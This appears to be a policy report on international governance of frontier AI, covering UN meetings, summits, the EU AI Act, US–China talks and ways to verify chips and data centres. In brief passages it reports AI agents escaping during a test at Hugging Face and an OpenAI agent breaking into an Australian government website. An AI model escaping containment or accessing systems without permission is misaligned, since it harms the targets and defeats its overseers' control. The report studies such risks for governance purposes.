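The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under the United Kingdom's presidency, and its second in December 2024, under the United States' presidency (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). Members also discussed disinformation and trustworthy AI in informal meetings. South Korea then arranged a high-level open debate for 24 September 2025, with Bengio among the expected speakers (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

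These meetings covered a wide range of subjects but produced little. In 2023 China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse," while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. On 31 December 2025, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) joined a statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

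The Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France called the meeting during its presidency of the Council, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it.

Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* record what they asked for.

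| Speaker | Rules and standards | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks | Fast incident reports and secure channels for warning of new threats |
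| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and common tests for dangerous models | Ways to verify commitments, and notice of incidents that affect global security |
| Delangue | Wider use of open-source AI | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did |

All four wanted better incident reporting, which would cost companies much less than a licence to train a model. They disagreed about how far governments should go beyond that. Bengio said no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, telling the Council, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

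Delangue was less worried about powerful AI itself than about only a few companies or countries having it. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This is a fair argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but releasing those models openly gives attackers access too.

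The executives' warnings deserve some caution because common standards could also favour large companies that can afford to meet them. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

### Where the permanent members stand

France argued that AI belongs on the Security Council's agenda because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. This argument fits the Council's reasoning about such weapons in resolution 1540. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and urged states to write rules within the UN.

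In February the US delegate told the Assembly to leave AI alone and return to "core missions" such as peace and security. France later presented AI as a question of peace and security, but the US government still objected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that would help countries build their own capacity.

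Kratsios said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He has a point, since a Council resolution could be out of date within months and hard to change. But poor understanding is also a good reason for a scientific panel, and his government had voted against this one. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

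China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and better regulation. He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and said every country should be free to choose its own technology, according to Siasat's *Tech leaders to UN*. China has supported the Panel, the Dialogue and Russia's draft. None of this shows that China would accept binding limits on its own developers. Its calls for open-source AI also suit Chinese companies that release their models openly.

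Russia wanted people to stay in control of AI but said that each state should decide for itself which controls are necessary, as Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Its delegate added that any dialogue must rest on consensus, but two months later Russia got its own draft through the Second Committee despite 57 objections.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster. He wanted a single set of global standards, but planned to pursue them through the G20 group of large economies, which the United Kingdom will lead in 2027, rather than through the UN.

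France had called the meeting as a briefing, a format in which members listen to speakers and make statements. The meeting does not appear to have produced a resolution or any other binding measure. A binding text would need American consent, and Kratsios's speech gave little sign that the United States would agree to one. The two main host states have started to deal with each other directly, through a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents that they agreed to that week.

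Amodei's proposal to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons might face the least resistance. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw such weapons for private groups, but it does not require AI companies to check whether their models could help someone make one. The Security Council could add that requirement without regulating AI in general, though the United States might still see this as a step towards the global system it rejects.

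The Council has continued to hear from companies. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told it that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was now under 24 hours. At that speed, a UN body could help governments prepare for attacks but could not coordinate a response to each one.

### Calls for a treaty without a committee to write it

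On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards." He thought it was too late to stop AI development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Instead he wanted thorough testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways for people to intervene. According to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, states might also need a new institution to set technical standards, possibly modelled on the UN's telecommunications and nuclear agencies.

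Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework. In the same week, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for governments to exercise binding international oversight of frontier AI. The EU's signature is another reason to think its objections to Russia's draft are largely procedural.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate that month, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A mention in a speech is weak evidence that a government would accept limits on its companies, but so many mentions make the subject harder for the Assembly to drop.

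At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN members to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, supported by independent oversight, Arab News reports. He also asked for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other.

The host governments and the Secretary-General had somewhat different priorities. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under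 human control. Developing countries may well back safety rules, but their support will probably depend on also getting access to the technology.

No UN committee appears to be negotiating a treaty on frontier AI. Neither Balakrishnan's suggestion nor Guterres's call was a formal proposal to create one, since Balakrishnan asked states to explore an idea and Guterres did not say whether his framework would be binding or who would draft it.

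A year would be very short for a treaty, since the cybercrime convention took nearly five years from the first resolution to an agreed text. It might be enough for non-binding principles. Negotiating the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue took eleven months after leaders agreed to create them, and that was before the United States turned against both. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the request will pass to his successor.

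### The separate talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss military AI in separate forums. The longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. States began informal talks there in 2014 and later assigned the subject to the convention's Group of Governmental Experts.

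The group works by consensus. In 2023 the parties asked it to draw up the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. Many states favour a ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limits on the rest. Forty-two of them said in September 2025 that the group's draft text was good enough to start negotiations. Others, including Russia and the United States, have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

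Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the General Assembly, where no single state can block them. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second, resolution 79/62, passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It led to consultations in New York in May 2025 that were open to all UN members, about a third of which have not joined the Geneva convention. In November 2025 the First Committee approved another text by 156 votes to 5, this time with the United States voting against.

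These votes show wide support for action, but the resolutions did not create a negotiating committee. They left the main work in Geneva, partly because the convention's parties include most of the leading military powers. A separate treaty could go ahead without those powers, but would then face the same problem as the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

The parties' review conference in November 2026 was the natural point to decide what should follow the group's mandate. 72news.ru, citing the newspaper Vzglyad, reports that the UN has postponed discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028. The one-line account does not identify the body or the terms of the decision, so the outcome remains unconfirmed. A delay would be consistent with the position of Russia, whose UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI.

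## Which forums outside the UN already deal with frontier AI?

Governments do most of their work on frontier AI outside the UN, in forums that have fewer members and usually more contact with the companies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) says that only a few states participate continuously in the most important of these forums. It describes the commitments states make there as soft law, meaning promises without legal force. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the first two AI summits. It found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none.

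### The AI summits

The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired since.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries each promised to decide which risks were intolerable, publish their thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These are the strictest promises to come out of the summits, but each company sets its own thresholds and no outside body enforces them.

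The later summits were larger and covered more topics. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused. In New Delhi a year later, 88 countries and international organisations, including China, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed a declaration largely about access to AI and its economic benefits. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

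The summits gained members as their subject moved away from catastrophic risk, much as Downs and colleagues would expect. But the hosts also had different priorities. The series has no permanent staff or founding text, so each host chooses the agenda, and India cared more about development than the United Kingdom had.

### The network of government institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 they formed a network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network does not include China, and Kenya is its only African member. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with measurement, evaluation and science.

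The network's members run the same tests on the same model and compare the results, which can vary with the language of the test or small differences in setup. In 2025 they tested AI agents for problems such as data leaks and fraud. Shared methods make it easier for one government to trust another's findings, but the network makes no rules and cannot stop a model's release.

The network also has no right to see a company's models. Individual institutes get access through voluntary agreements, and in 2024 the British and American institutes used that access to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Kenya belongs to the network but does not automatically get the same access. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it in public.

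### Company promises to the G7 and the White House

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The work is known as the Hiroshima process because Japan led the group that year. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing for risks before and after release, protecting models from theft and sharing information about incidents. About 50 governments have joined a group of supporters, but most had no part in writing it.

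In February 2025, the OECD began to collect reports on how companies apply the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI. Companies answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The reports make it easier to compare companies' practices, but nobody audits them, and a company can stop reporting without penalty.

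The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is narrower. President Trump signed it with the heads of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to "self-police" their work through internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

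An auditor could learn far more about a company than the OECD can from a questionnaire. How much this helps depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the results. No other government signed the accord, and it does not cover Chinese developers. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That risk may deter firms that need federal contracts and permits.

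Natorski argues that states keep the decisive role in AI forums even when companies take part. This is true of negotiations over declarations but less so of the companies' promises, because governments can decide what to ask for but the companies decide how to carry it out.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, set up an ad hoc committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the text, much as longer-lasting committees replaced the UN's first ones on space and the seabed. Eleven non-member states, including Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, also joined the talks. The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, less than five years after the study began. The UN cybercrime convention took about as long, with more than three times as many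 states taking part.

Civil society groups could attend the committee's full meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. Their exclusion made it easier for delegates to compromise, but it reduced the openness that Buchanan and Keohane want from a legitimate institution.

The Framework Convention on AI requires parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people a way to complain. It has three large gaps for frontier AI:

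- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it leaves out national defence altogether.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each state may choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to companies or to deal with companies by "other appropriate measures."

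The second gap matters because the July attack on Hugging Face began with a test and involved an unreleased model. A government could argue that the test falls under the treaty because it put other people's rights at risk, or that it falls outside the treaty because nobody expected the agents to escape.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed within seven months. It enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, but none did so in its first year. Its parties will report to each other on what they have done, but the treaty gives them no power to impose penalties and no access to companies' models.

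### The EU AI Act

The EU has the strongest legal powers over developers, because its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. All such companies must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk." Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers depend on developers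 wanting access to the EU's roughly 450 million consumers, so they are much weaker against a developer that can do without that market, or against a model that a company keeps for its own research.

### How the US–China dialogue began

The United States and China are the two main host states for frontier AI companies, and each can regulate companies that the other cannot. They held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

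The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that officials feared could break into government, banking and hospital systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that the model alarmed Beijing too.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue between the United States and China in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence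 Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence."

### Did the November exchange take place?

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the two governments' separate dialogue on AI went ahead. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that it took place.

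China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do.

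### What the incident channel would need

The two governments have not publicly defined an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who will answer on each side. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests in an article on the dialogue (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*) that the two sides first agree on how to grade risks. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report.

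In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the US and China would first need rules that make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments, because a government can only pass on what it knows. He thinks a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give earlier warning but could also reveal security weaknesses to a rival.

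Even a limited channel could be valuable. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, a quick and credible explanation might stop China from treating it as an attack. The channel might do less for other countries. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, but Australia would have no place in the channel. 玉渊谭天 proposes giving more countries a voice, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a way to include them.

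The link to trade is another weakness, because a quarrel over chips could end the AI safety talks. However, officials who negotiate on both together can trade a concession on one for progress on the other. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

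### Do small forums get closer to the developers?

| Forum | Who takes part | Main output | Legal force | Checking | Access to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 88 endorsers in 2026 | Declarations and company promises | None | None | Companies attend |
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | Shared testing methods | None | Joint tests of models | Some members test models before release |
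| G7 code | Seven countries and the EU | Code and public reports | None | Companies report on themselves | Written answers |
| White House accord | One country and six companies | Promises on internal controls | None | External auditors | Companies are signatories |
| Council of Europe convention | 57 countries and the EU negotiated it | Treaty | Binds parties once in force | Parties report to each other | None |
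| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Law | Binds companies | Commission can investigate | By legal power |
| US–China dialogue | Two countries | Talks and a planned incident channel | None announced | None announced | Through each government |

Participation at the extremes fits the idea that forums close to the developers exclude most affected states. Only one government signed the White House accord, and the institute network has ten members. By contrast, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's first Global Dialogue. In the same article, Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped create the Dialogue, complains that AI companies call for governments to act together but have not taken a meaningful part in UN discussions of AI.

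The cases in between suggest that a forum does not gain access simply by being small. The Council of Europe's talks left out more than two-thirds of the world's countries, yet the resulting treaty gives its parties no way to examine a model. The summits roughly tripled their list of endorsers and kept the companies involved, but lost much of their focus on catastrophic risk. The EU has access because it controls a large market, and the United States has it because the leading companies are under its jurisdiction. The British institute had neither advantage to the same degree, but it had skilled staff and could keep secrets.

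The need for secrecy favours small groups, because a company takes less risk by showing an unreleased model to one institute than to 193 governments, some of which may want to copy it. This is a reason to limit who handles the model, but not to limit who learns the results or helps choose the tests.

States outside a forum can still benefit from its work. If the EU forces a company to fix a dangerous model, users in Ghana will probably get the safer version too, because training a separate model for Europe would be expensive. But Ghana has no vote on what counts as dangerous, and would have no remedy if the company kept the model out of Europe and released it elsewhere.

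The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the US–China talks and the coalitions of like-minded states might eventually come together in UN processes. None of the seven arrangements appears to require its members to share what they learn with the UN's scientific panel.

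## Would an ad hoc committee suit frontier AI better than the existing forums?

An ad hoc committee would be better than the existing forums at producing rules that most states accept, because all 193 UN members could help write them. But it would have no inspectors, so it would be worse at finding out what AI companies are doing. Its treaty would bind the United States only if it joined.

Governments could also build something new. Four designs cover most of what people have suggested:

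- An Assembly committee drafts a framework convention on frontier AI, with general duties in the treaty and technical details in annexes.
- The Security Council orders every state to control the AI developers on its territory, much as resolution 1540 does for the private trade in weapons of mass destruction.
- The United States and China make an agreement with each other and later open it to all states.
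- States found a technical agency with the right to inspect data centres and test models.

### Four designs against nine criteria

| Criterion | Assembly committee | Security Council resolution | US–China agreement | Technical agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Clear, because the Assembly can create it by resolution | Arguable, because the Council must first find a threat to the peace | Clear, because each government controls its own policy | None yet, because states would have to write a statute |
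| Inclusion of affected states | Full, because all members can speak and vote | Poor, because only fifteen members vote | Poor, because others join after two states have set the terms | Potentially wide, because any state could join |
| Participation of capable actors | Doubtful, because the United States opposes global regulation | Good among states, because both main host states have permanent seats | Good, because the two states host most leading companies | Doubtful, because host states would have to admit inspectors |
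| Fair procedure | Good, because all members see the drafts and can propose changes | Weak, because the permanent members can settle a text in private | Weak, because outsiders see only the result | Mixed, because it could publish its standards but not company secrets |
| Technical expertise | Borrowed, mostly from the UN's scientific Panel | Weak, because diplomats rely on outside briefings | Good, because both governments can question their own developers | Good, if it can afford to hire specialists |
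| Power to bind | Limited to states that ratify | Strong, because it covers every UN member | Limited to two states at first | Limited to members, on the terms of the statute |
| Verification | None until the treaty provides for it | Weak, because states would report on their own laws | Partial, because each side has satellites but may refuse inspectors | Strongest, because inspection is its purpose |
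| Enforcement | Weak, unless the treaty withholds a benefit from violators | Strong against most states, absent against permanent members | Moderate, because each side can retaliate through trade | Indirect, because others must act on its findings |
| Speed | Slow at first, faster later if the annexes are easy to change | Fast to adopt, but hard to amend because of the veto | Fast to agree, but either side can leave | Slow to found, then able to update its standards often |

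The Council could act within months if the United States and China both wanted the rule, but no government appears to have proposed a Council resolution of this kind for AI.

Creating an agency depends on one of the other designs, because someone has to write its statute. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the General Assembly in December 1953. Twelve states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, drafted its statute, and a conference of more than 80 states approved it at UN headquarters in October 1956. The IAEA came into being in July 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower's speech.

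Under the same sequence, a small group including both main host states would draft a treaty on frontier AI, and an Assembly committee or conference would then open the draft to changes. The host states would be more likely to join a treaty they had drafted, and other states would have a say before it was final. This would work only if the United States agreed to open the draft to changes.

### What published proposals say about the venue

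*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies. A commission would assess the science, as the IPCC does for climate change. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint research project would work on making it safer. The UN's Panel now does much of the commission's proposed work, but no international body does the full job of the governance organisation.

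Ho and colleagues leave open whether states should create new bodies or adapt old ones. They suggest that small groups of leading states may have to deal with urgent risks first, but that lasting agreement needs broad membership. They also warn that a small group makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an agency that would start outside the UN, growing out of the institute network and the AI summits. The institutes would test models and agree on common methods, the summits would turn these into standards, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. A second agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards.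 Belfield says all this may take years or decades.

The summits and the network have put less weight on safety since he wrote, but the chip incentive is still plausible for countries that have to import chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would affect China less as Chinese chip factories improved.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes putting the UN at the centre of AI governance, through a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the UN's office for digital technology. The platform would coordinate the UN agencies that deal with AI, set standards and have some power of oversight, and states would gradually accept binding duties through conventions. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Contributors from Alibaba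 Cloud, Tencent and Chinese research institutes worked on the proposal, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme behind it.

The same contributors criticise export controls and rules written by "small cliques." China's government has an interest in both complaints, because US chip controls target China, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the institute network. But it also negotiates bilaterally with the United States, so it does not insist on the UN for everything.

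An Assembly committee would probably draft a framework convention, and such treaties can be too vague to be effective. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites advice from the researchers Maas and Villalobos to list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. It also describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others for a convention with nine possible protocols on sharing benefits, managing risks and making legitimate decisions.

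The Council of Europe's AI treaty illustrates the danger. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI, but finds no duty in it specific to general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it without taking on any such duty.

### What inspectors could check

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal duties with inspections. For frontier AI, inspectors could examine chips, data centres, models and incident reports.

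| What to check | What works now | What does not work yet | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Counting new chips at the few factories that make them | Measuring what each chip computes | The states where the factories are, or an agency they admit |
| Data centres | Satellite images of large sites, and visits to declared ones | Finding small or well-hidden sites | An agency, if the host state has joined; satellites need no permission |
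| Models | Tests before release, where a company allows them | Proof that a model has no dangerous ability | Host states and large markets, by law; a treaty could oblige all its parties to do so |
| Incidents | Reports from companies and victims | Confirming that companies report everything | Any of the four designs |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the hardware problem into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding undeclared ones. Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies are involved in making them. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and three companies make the memory they need.

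Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others but would still miss around a million.

A trusted server can help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, whereas it rates inspection visits as established but invasive. It also suggests that governments could use export controls to test such methods before a treaty depends on them.

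Finding out what a chip is computing is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a tamper-proof meter on each chip, which might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can already tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

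### How small a data centre could inspectors find?

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while 100 chips fit inside a shipping container.

Whether this is good enough depends on a treaty's limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training a model with more than a fixed number of calculations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 achieves about 40% of its rated speed, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

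| Limit (calculations) | H100 chips needed to reach it in 30 days | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 1,000 | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ | About 10,000 | Borderline |
| 10²⁶ | About 100,000 | Yes, unless the operator hides it very well |
| 10²⁷ | About 1 million | Almost certainly |

A patient violator could use fewer chips for longer. With 100,000 chips, it would reach the highest limit in about ten months.

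Cheaper training will make detection harder. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years, or about 316-fold over five years. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 300 in five years. The agency would have to lower its limit to keep covering the same abilities, and would then have to find sites that satellites cannot pick out.

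IAEA inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq before 1991. They checked the material Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. States later agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. Six of the eight AI proposals include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The chemical weapons treaty has allowed these since 1997, though no party is known to have requested one.

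Rivals would also have to trust the inspectors. An agency with staff from many countries might help, because neither the United States nor China would have to admit the other's officials. Rivals can also inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union began doing at missile sites in 1988. Those visits were easier to accept because counting missiles does not reduce their value, whereas a visitor to an AI company could learn valuable secrets.

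### Testing models and reporting incidents

Tests of a model come closer to measuring what governments want to know. A test can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but a model that fails the test may still be able to. Results also go out of date quickly. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies update their models almost every week.

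Some chips have a sealed area that could, in principle, prove that a company ran a particular test and got a particular result, without revealing the model. Ansari reports that current versions do not work across many chips at once, which frontier training requires. For now, an agency would need the company's cooperation or a law in the host state that compels it.

Incident reports need no new hardware, but they depend on a company noticing a problem and admitting it. The break-in at the Australian government website, for example, took about three months to become public. A treaty could require companies to keep records of what their agents do and protect employees who report violations, which would make incidents harder to conceal.

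### How far would AI move in five years?

At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Brazil and six other countries had proposed to start negotiating rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties, which work by consensus, agreed on 21 November only to develop a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

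A committee that can vote would avoid that kind of deadlock, but the cybercrime committee could vote and still needed about five years. A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon: the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. If it doubles every four months, five years contain

60 ÷ 4 = 15 doublings, and 2¹⁵ = 32,768

A model that could do one-hour tasks at the start would have successors that could do tasks of 32,768 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. This figure assumes a steady trend and is not a forecast. Progress could slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. The measure also relies heavily on software tasks with clear right answers, and progress may be slower in messier work. The length of task a model can do doesn't measure danger directly,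 because a short task can do great harm.

Putting technical details in annexes would let states update them sooner. The convention could require states to test the most capable models and report serious incidents, while the annexes would specify which models, tests and incidents this covers. Aaron Scher and colleagues use this approach in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so that technical limits can change much faster than the main articles. They point out that states have never formally amended the NPT or the Outer Space Treaty.

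Two older treaties show how quickly annexes can change. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the change binds all of them six months after notice. The chemical weapons treaty also has an easier procedure for changing its lists. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an addition that October, and it took effect 20 months later.

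| Growth of the task horizon during | If it doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-year negotiation | 32,768-fold | 380-fold | 32-fold |
| A 20-month change to an annex | 32-fold | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| A six-month change to an annex | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |

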